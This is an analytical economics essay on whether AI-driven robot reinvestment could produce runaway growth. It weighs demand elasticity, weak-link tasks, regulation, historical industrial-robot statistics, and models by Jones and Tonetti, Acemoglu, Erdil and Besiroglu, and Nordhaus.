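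This argument is stronger for the long run than for the first few years. An automated economy needs advanced AI and a great many chips, which only a few countries can supply now. Binder mentions that the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. If the governments of these few countries agreed, they could hold back other countries for a while. Their control would weaken as more countries learned to make the chips and train the AI.

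A summary of Binder's interview with Forethought, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, describes roughly annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. His figures support something close to this if regulation only causes delays. If new buildings stood idle or unfinished for an average of two years and equipment for about five weeks, the economy could still grow at a rate of 0.48 a year and double in 17 months. His faster rates for changed production methods assume that permits take no time, so they don't apply under heavy regulation.

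Limits on quantity would have a much larger effect than delays. A delay slows each round of reinvestment, but each round is still larger than the last. If a government approved only a fixed number of new power plants each year, the rounds would stop getting larger. If those plants added 10% of today's generating capacity each year, capacity would take ten years to double and another 20 to double again, however quickly robots could build the plants.

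## Why returns could fall: cheaper robot work, limited demand and tasks that stay human

Even if governments approved every factory and power plant, owners would stop adding robots once another robot no longer earned back its cost. In the two-exponent model, earnings per robot fall as R^(−a) as the stock of robots, R, grows, and growth fades if a is larger than b, the exponent for falling costs. The earlier examples assumed values for a, but its actual value depends on how much more robot work customers buy when the price drops and on how much of the economy's work still needs people.

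### The price of robot work

Owners of the first robots in a job can charge close to a human wage, because the customer's alternative is to hire a person. Adding a few more robots hardly lowers that price, since even 5 million robots that each did one person's work would equal only 3% of the US labour force, which Erdil and Besiroglu put at 165 million. But once robots do most of a job, they compete mainly with one another, and their owners have to cut prices to find more work.

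The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant and every robot does the same amount of work, earnings per robot fall as R^(−1/ε), so a = 1/ε.

Suppose ε is 2 and the number of robots rises a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000. The price of their work falls to 100^(−1/2), or a tenth, of its earlier level, so a robot that earned $100,000 a year now earns $10,000. The fleet's total revenue rises tenfold, from $100 million to $1 billion a year, but each robot takes ten times as long to pay for itself unless robots have become cheaper. The table shows the effect of the same hundredfold rise at other elasticities.

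| ε | a | Earnings per robot | Total revenue |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1/10,000 | 1/100 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/100 | unchanged |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1/10 | 10 times |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1/4.6 | 22 times |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1/2.5 | 40 times |

Growth runs away only if b > a. If the cost of a robot halves after n doublings of output, b is 1/n, so the condition becomes ε > n. At the learning rate of the whole economy (n = 3), customers would have to buy more than 3% extra robot work for every 1% off the price. At the rate of Unitree's four-legged robots, they would have to buy more than 4.4% extra. At ARK's optimistic rate, they would have to buy only a little over 1% extra. Very little general-purpose robot work is on sale yet, so there is no good measurement of ε to compare with these thresholds.

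Running costs make the problem worse. A robot that brings in $100,000 and costs $20,000 a year to run has net earnings of $80,000. With ε at 2, four times as many robots would halve each robot's revenue to $50,000 and cut its net earnings to $30,000. With 25 times as many, each robot's revenue would only just cover its running costs, so another robot would earn nothing even if it were free. To grow further, owners would need cheaper power, repairs and supervision as well as cheaper robots.

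Computers are a useful precedent for robots. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of US private-business income paid to computers rose to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although the amount of computing has grown enormously. With that fall in share, if the economy grew by 2% a year for 25 years, total payments to computers would have risen by only about 15%.

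Computing power kept multiplying as its price collapsed, because the cost of producing it collapsed too. Falling earnings per machine therefore don't have to stop the number of machines from growing. But robots are unlikely to get cheaper as quickly as transistors did, because so much of a robot is metal, motors and gears.

### Competition and profit margins

Competition affects who has the money to reinvest. In the first nine months of 2025, Unitree's gross margin on humanoids was 62.9%, so each sale covered the direct cost of making that robot and about 1.7 more. If competition cut the margin to 20%, Unitree would have to sell four robots to pay for one extra, before spending anything on research.

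When robot prices fall, buyers gain what the maker loses, and their robots pay for themselves sooner. But buyers also compete, so a warehouse that saves money with robots has to lower its prices when its rivals buy the same robots. Its customers may then spend the savings on holidays. According to Binder, people now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, so most of a saving that reaches them is likely to leave the reinvestment loop.

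New owners will keep entering until a robot earns only an ordinary return. In the earlier fast case, a $100,000 robot earned $240,000 a year and a fifth of the robots wore out annually. If investors will accept a 10% annual return, they will keep buying until net earnings per robot fall to $30,000 a year, which covers $20,000 of wear and a $10,000 return. With ε at 2 and no running costs, the number of robots would have to rise 64-fold for earnings to fall that far. After that, a fleet that reinvested everything could grow by only 10% a year, because its self-funded growth rate equals its return.

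Competition can still speed up the spread of robots before that point. A monopolist might keep prices high and sell few robots, while competing makers would build more and borrow to pay for them. The stock of robots would grow faster, but its own earnings would fund a smaller share of that growth.

### How much do people want?

Demand for any one product is limited. A town needs only so many parcels sorted, and halving the price of sorting won't double the number of parcels. Farming shows this on a larger scale. Aghion, Jones and Jones note in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that agriculture's share of output and employment is falling toward zero, as is manufacturing's in many countries, although both sectors have become far more productive.

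When one market is full, robot owners can move to another. A general-purpose robot, unlike a welding arm, could switch from handling parcels to working in kitchens without a new body. Cheap robot work would also create demand for things that few people buy now. Binder estimates that the world would need more than ten times today's physical output for everyone to live like wealthy Americans, and that doesn't include custom-built mansions or round-the-clock personal care. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output by orders of magnitude, and would require no new technology if resources were plentiful enough.

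Unmet need raises a robot's earnings less than these figures suggest, because poor people can't pay rich-country prices. Suppose a house takes $40,000 of building labour and a family can afford only $10,000 for it. Robots will build that house only if they do the work for a quarter of the old price. A great many families are in this position, so demand could be very elastic and total revenue could keep growing as the price falls. But each robot would still earn less than the ones that built houses for the rich. If robots also took the family's jobs, what it could pay would depend on who owned the robots and how governments shared the proceeds.

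Investment and military rivalry could absorb much of the output for a while. Binder argues that an automated economy could expand its arsenal without defence workers and with ever fewer soldiers, which would remove one current limit on how many weapons a country can use. But military drones don't generate revenue to pay for more drones, so taxpayers would have to fund every purchase.

Robot makers are still a long way from running out of things people want. A stock of 50,000 humanoid robots could grow a thousandfold and still be less than a third the size of the US labour force. Makers are more likely to run out of jobs their current models can do.

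### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described an effect now called Baumol's cost disease, which occurs when productivity rises quickly in some industries and slowly in others. Wages rise across the economy because slow industries have to compete for staff. The slow industries therefore become more expensive relative to the fast ones and take up a growing share of spending.

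For example, a household spends $50 on manufactured goods and $50 on childcare, and always buys them in the same proportion. Robots then cut the cost of the goods by 90%. The same bundle now costs $55, so the household can afford 1.8 bundles for its $100. If the cost of goods falls by another 90%, it can afford 1.98. Even free goods could only double its consumption, because childcare would then take the entire budget. These gains also require former factory workers to become childcare workers, or there would be no extra childcare to buy.

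Economists call a task like childcare a weak link if it is essential to production and improves slowly. They often illustrate the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. Making the rest of the shuttle ten times better would not have saved it.

Aghion and colleagues turn Baumol's observation into a model. Machines do a share β of all tasks and people do the rest. With K for the quantity of machines, L for the number of workers and A for the general level of technology, output is

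Y = A·[β^(1−ρ)·K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where ρ is negative because the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ = 1/(1−ρ). It is zero if production needs every task in fixed proportions, and closer to 1 if more of one task can largely make up for less of another.

As K grows without limit, K^ρ shrinks to zero, and output approaches

Y = A·L·(1−β)^((1−ρ)/ρ).

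That amount is finite no matter how many machines there are. If people stay essential for some tasks and β stops rising, extra robots eventually add almost nothing.

The model also connects weak links to the price of robot work. When machines are very plentiful, each machine's earnings fall as K^(−1/σ), so a approaches 1/σ. With σ at 0.3, a is about 3.3, and the cost of a robot would have to fall by 90% with every doubling of the stock to keep up with the fall in earnings. A permanent weak link would therefore stop runaway growth in the long run at any plausible learning rate.

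Weak links can also explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth explode. In one of the model's examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The economy grows at a steady rate, and workers still receive about two-thirds of all income even though their share of the tasks shrinks toward zero. Charles Jones, a co-author of the model, points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he explains that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

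### If 5% of tasks stay human

Suppose machines do 95% of tasks in unlimited quantities, while people do the other 5% as before. Jones and Tonetti show that output rises by a factor of

(1/0.05)^(σ/(1−σ)) = 20^(σ/(1−σ)).

They set σ at 0.3, so an economy with infinite machine work on nineteen tasks out of twenty would be only 3.6 times as productive. By the same method, unlimited automation of all office work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by about 18%, and unlimited software would raise it by less than 1%.

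Binder objects that people replaced by machines can take up the remaining work. If people are needed for one task in 20, he argues, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers. Jones and Tonetti's formula leaves this out because it holds the output of the human tasks constant. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version, everyone moves to the remaining tasks and output rises by a factor of 20^(1/(1−σ)). The next table adds an intermediate case and assumes that newcomers are as productive as the people already in those jobs.

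| σ | Nobody moves | One in ten moves | Everybody moves |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 2.9 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 10 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 58 | 400 |

Binder's 20-fold figure assumes that σ is zero, which is pessimistic about how well tasks can replace one another, and that all displaced workers move to the remaining jobs, which is very optimistic about retraining. The pessimism about tasks leaves some room for error about retraining. With σ at 0.3, output would rise tenfold even if only a tenth of the displaced workers could do the remaining jobs.

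The speed of an industrial explosion makes retraining harder. An economy that doubles every year grows 20-fold in a little over four years, about as long as an electrician's apprenticeship. In that time, the share of workers in the remaining jobs would have to rise from 5% to 100%. AI systems could help by guiding newcomers through the work, as in Forethought's first stage. But if σ were zero and only a tenth of the displaced workers moved, the economy would reach its limit after about a year and a half.

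Binder expects that engineers will probably have automated the last tasks by the time output has grown 20-fold. If this guess is wrong, growth drops back to the rate at which the number of workers and their skills increase. His reply is good evidence that a few hard-to-automate tasks wouldn't prevent a large jump in output, but not that growth could continue afterwards.

Which tasks stay human also matters. Jones and Tonetti's examples include helping a confused dementia patient through the night, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. The first three could hold back the growth of measured output, because people would spend most of their money on them, but a robot factory needs none of them. Electrical work matters more to industrial growth, because construction makes up almost a fifth of Binder's fastest-growing economy. An industrial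 explosion could therefore happen even if some of what people buy still needed human work, but it would be slower if mining, building or repair did.

### Simulated growth with weak links

Jones and Tonetti also simulate a feedback loop in which new ideas make machines more productive, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for research into further ideas. They run the simulation with two sets of numbers, one from the US private sector since 1950 and one from the computer industry, where machines have improved much faster.

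| | Continuation of past automation | Whole economy like the computer industry |
|---|---:|---:|
| How much faster machines improve than people at a task | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 9.6% by 2040 |
| Infinite income | not this century | before 2060 |

Growth accelerates in both columns, but so slowly in the first that incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. Income becomes infinite in the second column only if no essential task stays human forever. If some do, growth eventually falls to a low rate, because people improve at those tasks by only about 0.5% a year.

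If automation continues at past rates, the simulation gives nearly the same growth for the next 75 years whether or not machines can eventually do everything. A few decades of moderate growth would therefore not show whether robots will reach a permanent limit.

Both columns depend on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. Its estimates of the automated share of private-sector tasks were 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

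Their model has a threshold for explosive growth, much like the elasticity E for robots. Growth explodes if

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43·x)/3%

is above 1, where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The past rate of 1.7% gives a Φ just below 1, and 4% gives about 2. Φ reaches 1 when x is about 1.75%, so an error of a twentieth of a percentage point in ChatGPT's estimates could put the private sector on the other side of the threshold. It would make little difference to growth before 2075, since an explosion with Φ barely above 1 takes a very long time to build up. The slow start is therefore a more reliable result than the long-run outcome.

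The paper is preliminary, and its figures have changed between versions. In February, Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduced an abstract in which machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people. The March version gives a gap of at least 3 points, though the definitions differ slightly. By July, growth in 2040 under the fastest scenario had risen from 9.6% to 13%, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

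Bayesian Investor accepts the model but predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects general-purpose robots to do the work of a typical person by around 2030. The remaining weak links would then be inputs such as energy, which investment can expand. The argument seems right about how such robots would change the model's results, but the 2030 date is doubtful. It relies partly on AI systems' rapid progress on cognitive tasks and assumes that physical tasks will follow. Figure's humanoids still failed 44% of their household trials in 2026.

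The model's structure may also be too pessimistic. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that ideas in the model improve all tasks at once, while real companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks, where a solution would be worth the most. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers that investment could expand, and it assumes that AI won't change how research works. Coey concedes that such changes are much easier to suggest than to build into a working model. Directed research would help most with tasks that are merely difficult to automate, and wouldn't help with tasks that customers want a person to do.

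### Acemoglu's small estimate

In the best-known low forecast, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu (2025) estimates AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of tasks it affects by the average cost saving per task. This method uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total output in proportion to that part's size. For example, if AI affected 5% of the economy's tasks by value and cut their cost by 15%, productivity would rise by a one-time 0.75%.

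MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise GDP by 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years and productivity by roughly 0.05% a year. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, gives about 0.06% a year for the 2024 working paper. Acemoglu's method can also produce a much larger figure. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his data choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, more than ten times as much.

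Acemoglu takes the share of tasks affected and the savings from existing studies of AI at work. Binder objects that this essentially freezes AI at its 2023 capabilities for a decade. The objection is fair if anyone treats the estimate as a limit on what later AI systems or robots could do. In the illustrative calculation, raising both the affected share and the saving to 50% would lift the gain from 0.75% to 25%, but Hulten's theorem is not reliable for changes that large.

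Acemoglu's estimate is harder to dismiss as a forecast for the first few years. Firms can take a long time to find profitable uses for a technology, even if it improves quickly, and nine out of ten executives in the large survey cited earlier reported no effect of AI on productivity or employment. But his estimate doesn't include a reinvestment loop in which extra output pays for more artificial workers, so it can't show whether such a loop would fade.

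### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine reasons why AI that could replace most human labour might still not produce growth of 30% a year, and judge how likely each is to prevent it.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or other inputs that can't expand quickly | Unlikely |
| Slow automation | Unlikely |
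| AI systems too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | Unlikely |
| Growth that statistics fail to record | Unlikely |
| Research that is harder than expected | Very unlikely |
| People's preference for human-made goods and services | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies that did not accelerate growth | Very unlikely |
| Physical limits | Very unlikely |

These verdicts can still fit the even odds that Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth, because nine small chances can add up to a large one. As an illustration, if the five "unlikely" objections each had a 12% chance of preventing explosive growth, the other four each had a 3% chance, and all nine were independent, there would be a 53% chance that at least one would prevent it. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections tend to hold or fail together, which lowers the combined chance. For instance, if many AI systems working in parallel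 turned out to be very good at solving problems, they would find ways around several bottlenecks.

Some people will pay to watch a human chess player or see a human therapist, however good the machines are. How much such preferences limit output depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu think these preferences apply to 5% to 10% of present tasks and use a σ of about 0.7, so output could still rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Under assumptions they regard as pessimistic, with a quarter of tasks staying human and a σ of one-third, output would rise eightfold. For growth to average 30% a year, that rise would have to happen in less than eight years.

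Jones and Tonetti have a good reason for using a lower σ. Most published estimates, including the range of 0.45 to 0.87 that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, measure how easily firms replace workers with equipment. When equipment gets cheaper, firms use it for additional tasks, which makes workers and equipment look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks themselves are. These estimates are therefore an upper limit for σ. Erdil and Besiroglu's pessimistic value for σ is closer to a central estimate, and they are probably too quick to call this objection very unlikely.

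Erdil and Besiroglu take slow automation more seriously. They suggest that one plausible cause is the difficulty of automating physical tasks. If physical work needs far more computing power, data and research than office work, the gains from automation could spread over many decades. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only about 12% a year. They consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition, and the same rise over 40 years would average 26% a year.

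Growth would speed up over that time, because automating the last tasks raises output the most. Suppose σ is zero, displaced workers can do any remaining job, and machines take over 1% of the original tasks every year. Output doubles in the first 50 years, then reaches ten times its starting level after 90 years and 100 times after 99. In such an economy, robots could spend decades taking over warehouse and factory jobs while growth stayed below 5% a year, and growth would become explosive only when very few human tasks were left.

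## What sixty years of industrial robots show

Factories have used robots for about sixty years, mostly mechanical arms that weld, lift or load. These robots have earned enough for their owners to keep buying more, so their history shows what happens to the number of robots when owners can reinvest.

### The Chinese wave

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, counts reprogrammable machines that can do more than one industrial job and excludes consumer products such as robot vacuum cleaners. Using this count, bne IntelliNews' *New industrial robots installed per year* (2026) reports that China, the United States, Japan, Germany and South Korea all installed similar numbers of robots in 2011. By 2023, China was installing twelve times as many as in 2011, while none of the other four had doubled its number. China's annual installations therefore grew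 by about 23% a year, doubling roughly every three years and four months.

The table gives the figures since then. Installations come from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026, and robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers from IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026). The stocks are IFR estimates that the Japan Robot Association (JARA) reprints in *Operational stock of industrial robots at year-end in selected countries*.

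| | Stock, end of 2024 | Stock growth in 2021 | Stock growth in 2024 | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 workers, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| World | 4,664,000 | 14.9% | 8.9% | over 600,000 | +11% | 152 |
| China | 2,027,000 | 28.2% | 15.5% | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| Japan | 450,000 | 5.2% | 3.5% | 36,200 | −19% | 452 |
| United States | 394,000 | 8.8% | 3.1% | 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
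| South Korea | 392,000 | 6.9% | 2.9% | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | 279,000 | 7.5% | 3.5% | under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |

The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025 and passed 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. That growth is a little slower than the six-year doubling Forethought reported.

The stock of robots grew by about 451,000 in 2021, 378,000 in 2023 and 420,000 in 2025. The stock was 54% larger at the start of 2025 than at the start of 2021, but it grew by fewer robots, so the elasticity E, which is above 1 in runaway growth, was slightly below zero. The comparison may be unfair, because some firms in 2021 were probably making purchases they had put off during the pandemic. But measuring from the low point of 2023 still gives an E of only about 0.6, and the rounding in the 2025 figure is too small to raise it to 1.

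For several years, China's stock of robots grew by roughly the same number each year. It gained about 270,000 robots in 2021 and 272,000 in 2024, so its percentage growth rate almost halved. The jump in installations in 2025 probably lifted growth to about 16%, slightly above the 2024 rate, but one year is too little to show that the slowdown has ended.

Outside China, the robot stock grew by 6.6% in 2022, 5.2% in 2023 and 4.4% in 2024. China accounted for two-thirds of the world's growth over those three years. A large country that starts buying robots late can make the world total grow quickly even as growth slows in older markets. India might be next, since its annual installations grew by an average of 27% a year from 2020 to 2025. But it installed only 10,500 robots in 2025, and if that growth rate continued, it would take almost 15 years to install as many robots a year as China does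 now.

The Chinese wave also owed much to money and machines from outside the robot industry. Chinese makers' share of their home market rose from about 28% to 57% over the decade to 2024, according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). Foreign companies built most of the earlier robots, and the buyers paid for them by selling phones, cars and other goods. Even faster growth of this kind wouldn't meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, because the inputs from outside the loop were growing too.

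### How much room is left in factories

The number of robots per worker shows how much a market might still grow, but China's figures have been revised so much that older comparisons are misleading. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, gave China 567 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024, more than Germany or Japan. IFR later switched to new Chinese employment data, and The Robot Report gives the revised figure as 166. The number of robots did not change, but the old figure implies about 36 million manufacturing workers and the new one about 122 million.

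The revision also lowered the world average. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) reports that the average rose from 74 to 162 in the seven years to 2023 on the old basis, and Müller puts it at 177 in 2024. IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gives a revised 2024 average of 132. The 2025 average of 152 is therefore a rise, although it is lower than the old figures for 2023 and 2024. South Korea's published figure also fell, from 1,220 to 1,066, more likely because the count of workers changed than because the country lost 50,000 robots in a year.

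For countries with comparable figures, Innovation Post's *Nelle fabbriche italiane più robot della media UE* shows rises of 16% in China, 5% in the United States, 4% in Germany and 1% in Japan between 2024 and 2025.

If every country reached South Korea's robot density, the world would have about 35 million industrial robots, roughly seven times as many as now. That is just under three doublings, which would take about 20 years at the recent pace. South Korea has installed around 31,000 robots a year since 2019 with no upward trend, although the IFR expects new investment by car makers to raise demand in 2027.

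Many countries may level off sooner, because robots are concentrated in cars and electronics, two industries that are large in South Korea. These industries bought 47% of the world's new robots in 2024, based on Müller's figures. Japan's car industry had 1,531 robots per 10,000 workers in 2023, according to IFR's *Japan's car industry has highest robot installations in five years*. That is more than three times the level in Japanese manufacturing as a whole. A country that mainly makes clothing or furniture would have much less work for today's robot arms.

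### Japan, where robots already build robots

Among the large markets, Japan is the closest to saturation. It installed about 44,500 robots in 2024, but its stock rose by only 15,000, so some 29,000 must have been removed from the count. If as many were removed in 2025, the 36,200 new robots raised the stock by only about 1.5%. If installations fell by another fifth, the stock would stop growing.

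The often reported fall in Japan's robot stock after about 2000 could come from the method of counting. The economist Daiji Kawaguchi describes a series that adds up the robots that Japanese makers shipped to domestic customers and removes each one after exactly 12 years. If makers shipped 60,000 robots in one year and 40,000 twelve years later, the series would fall by 20,000, even if every old robot still worked. A drop in domestic purchases would leave Japan with fewer working robots if manufacturers had moved plants abroad, but not if robots were lasting longer and didn't need replacing.

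Japan's stock of factory robots later grew at a moderate rate. IFR's *Record 435,000 robots now working in Japan's factories* (2024) puts the growth at 6% a year from 2018 to 2023, which implies a stock of about 325,000 in 2018.

Japan is also the best case for studying why robots that build robots did not lead to runaway growth. FANUC, one of the country's largest robot makers, has long used its own robots to make new ones. If putting robots on a robot assembly line were enough to start the physical loop, it would have started decades ago.

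National figures suggest that demand, rather than the supply of robots, limited growth in robot use. Japan exported 160,801 robots in 2023, or 78% of its output, so it made about 206,000. It had 414,000 robots at work at the start of that year, so it built about one new robot for every two it already had. If Japan had kept them all, its stock would have grown by about 44% after retirements and, at that rate, doubled in under two years. The stock grew by only 5% because most of the customers were abroad and Japanese factories didn't want that many more robots.

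A simple example shows how most new robots leave the reinvestment loop. Suppose a robot factory uses 1,000 robots to make 10,000 a year. To expand its own robot workforce by a tenth, it would need to keep only 100 of them, or 1% of its output. The other 9,900 go to car plants and warehouses, where they weld doors or stack boxes instead of making more robots. The factory expands when its customers order more, and robots are a small part of what it needs to expand. It also has to buy castings, motors, chips and electricity from industries that mostly rely on people.

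Orders can also fall. Japanese robot exports fell 23% from 2022 to 2023, a drop of 47,000 machines, and more automation in the robot factories could not have made foreign customers buy them. Demand has since recovered. M Report's *JARA Forecasts Industrial Robot Orders to Reach Record ¥1.22 Trillion in 2026* attributes the expected record partly to investment in AI infrastructure and chips, while domestic demand stays weak, especially from car makers.

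People still do much of the work of making robots. Of all new robots in 2025, 59% handled materials or tended machines and 16% welded or soldered, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. The other quarter did everything else, including assembly. A robot that loads a lathe helps make parts for other robots, but someone still has to maintain the lathe, wire the finished robot and find the cause if it fails a test.

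### What buyers did when robots got cheaper

If customers set the pace, the reinvestment loop depends on how many more robots they buy when the price falls. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) estimated this from Japanese sales records for 1978 to 2017, which separate robots by the job they do. It compared industries whose robots fell in price by different amounts. Welding robots became much cheaper, which mostly helped makers of cars and other vehicles, while the assembly robots used by electronics firms fell less in price.

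Adachi and colleagues found that a 1% fall in price led industries to adopt 1.54% more robots. A surge in demand could itself change the price and distort this estimate, so they repeated the analysis with export prices, and again without the car and electrical industries, which bought the most robots. The main results held.

Halving the price would thus almost triple the number of robots and raise total spending on them by about 45%. That increase is too small for runaway growth at ordinary learning rates. An elasticity of demand of 1.54 corresponds to a = 1/1.54, or 0.65, in the two-exponent model, so the cost of a robot would have to fall by more than 36% with every doubling of output for b to exceed a. Of the learning rates for robots and the whole economy given earlier, only ARK's is that high.

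The same model gives a rough idea of where growth might end. If robots last 12 years, about 8.3% of them wear out annually, so the present growth of 9% needs purchases worth 17.3% of the stock. With b at 0.33, the stock would level off at

R* = (0.173/0.083)^(1/(0.65 − 0.33)) ≈ 10,

or ten times today's 5 million. This is an illustration with invented wear and learning rates, but it is not far from the 35 million robots that the world would have at South Korea's density.

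An elasticity estimated from past sales could be too low or too high for the next generation of robots. It comes mainly from comparing industries that already had some use for robots, so it could be too low if a new kind of robot created demand in hospitals or on building sites. It could be too high because robots usually improved as they got cheaper. Adachi and colleagues treat the falling price as a sign of better technology too, so some of the extra purchases may have come from these improvements rather than the lower price.

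### Did adopters grow at others' expense?

Japanese industries that bought more robots also hired more people. Adachi and colleagues estimate that a 1% fall in robot prices raised employment by 0.44%. Robots replaced some workers, but they also lowered production costs, so firms sold more and needed more staff for the remaining tasks. This resembles a reinvestment loop, though much of the money went into larger factories and payrolls instead of more robots.

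The results for local labour markets differ widely. The next table shows the effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers. It includes Adachi and colleagues' version of the US estimate by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo.

| Local areas in | Change in employment | Equivalent for 100 more robots among 100,000 workers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Japan | +2.2% | 2,200 more jobs |
| United States | −1.6% | 1,600 fewer jobs |

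A hundred robots can't directly do the work of 1,600 people or create work for 2,200. If the estimates are right, most of the effect must come from whole plants expanding or shrinking and from the businesses around them. The estimates could also reflect other changes in the same places, although both studies use statistical methods meant to exclude them.

Evidence from other countries is inconclusive. Adachi and colleagues cite a German study by Wolfgang Dauth and others in which robots reduced manufacturing jobs but added service jobs. They also cite Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who found that robots raised productivity and wages across a group of rich countries.

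Japan may differ from the United States because it adopted robots very early and made them domestically, two facts noted in a column from RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. When a Japanese car plant bought a robot, the robot maker's staff gained work as well. Japan was also a major exporter, so its factories could take sales from competitors abroad. A study of Japan alone would miss any jobs lost in other countries as a result.

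The same difficulty affects comparisons between firms. Suppose one firm buys robots and grows from 100 to 110 workers, while two rivals lose sales to it and shrink from 100 to 92 each. The adopter has grown by 10%, and by even more relative to its rivals, but the three firms together have lost six jobs. A growing firm is also more likely to buy robots, so some of its hiring might have happened anyway. Hiring by adopters is therefore weak evidence that an entire industry will add workers.

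A firm that adopts robots can buy more of them with the revenue from customers it wins from rivals, but once those rivals have bought robots or closed, it can grow only as fast as the whole market. Early adopters' growth rates therefore probably overstate how fast firms would grow if they all used robots.

Cheaper robots can also hold down the wages of the workers they compete with. Adachi found that a 10% fall in the cost of Japanese robots was associated with wage growth about 1.2% a year lower in the affected US occupations between 1992 and 2007. Slower wage growth would reduce how much the next robot saves its buyer.

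### Nordhaus's tests for runaway growth

Robot counts cover a small part of the economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus proposed a wider set of tests for whether computers and software were about to cause runaway growth. He calls an economy's computers, software and similar equipment "information capital", and sets the threshold for a singularity at growth of 20% a year.

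In his model, everything depends on how easily information capital can replace other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, slow-growing labour eventually holds back the economy, as it does with weak links. If it is above 1, capital takes over more and more of production. Once it does nearly all the work, output grows at the rate

g = h + s·Y/K

where h is the yearly improvement in information capital, s the share of output that people save, and Y/K the output from each unit of capital. Because better technology raises Y/K by h each year, the growth rate itself keeps rising. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, improvement of 10% a year and a constant number of workers. Growth stayed ordinary for decades and went off the chart after about 70 years. Wages also soared in this simulation, even though workers' share of income shrank toward zero.

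Such an economy should leave traces before it takes off, and Nordhaus looked for them in US data up to about 2015.

| Test | What runaway growth would require | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | Elasticity above 1 | Close to 1, so ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | A rising rate | A peak in the 1950s, and 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income | A rise toward 100% | A rise of almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
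| Capital compared with output | A rise that gets faster | A slow fall |
| Information capital's share of all capital | A rise toward 100% | A rise, though computer equipment's share had recently fallen |
| Productivity outside information industries | Fast growth, if official figures miss gains from computers | No broad acceleration |

Only two of the six tests pointed toward runaway growth, and neither suggested that it was near. In the simulation, growth passed 20% a year when capital's share of income reached about 80%. If that share kept rising at its recent pace, the United States would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years.

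Nordhaus also tested whether consumers shifted their spending toward the goods whose prices fell fastest, using US data on 89 types of goods and services since 1929. Spending shifted slightly away from those goods, which slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1% a year. In his model, even a strong shift toward them would have made growth faster but not infinite.

The date of 2100 is the weakest part of this work, because it assumes that capital's share keeps rising by the same amount each year. If the share starts at 40% and rises by 0.47 points a year, it takes 85 years to reach 80%. If the yearly rise doubles every 20 years, it takes about 40 years. Assuming a constant rise leaves out the acceleration that Nordhaus is testing for, so his tests are better at showing that runaway growth had not begun by 2015 than at predicting when it could begin.

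More recent evidence still shows little sign of runaway automation. Jones and Tonetti found that computers' share of US private-business income has fallen since the late 1990s, whereas in Nordhaus's runaway case information capital eventually earns nearly all income. The world's stock of industrial robots grew at almost the same rate in 2025 as in 2024, and more slowly than in 2021.

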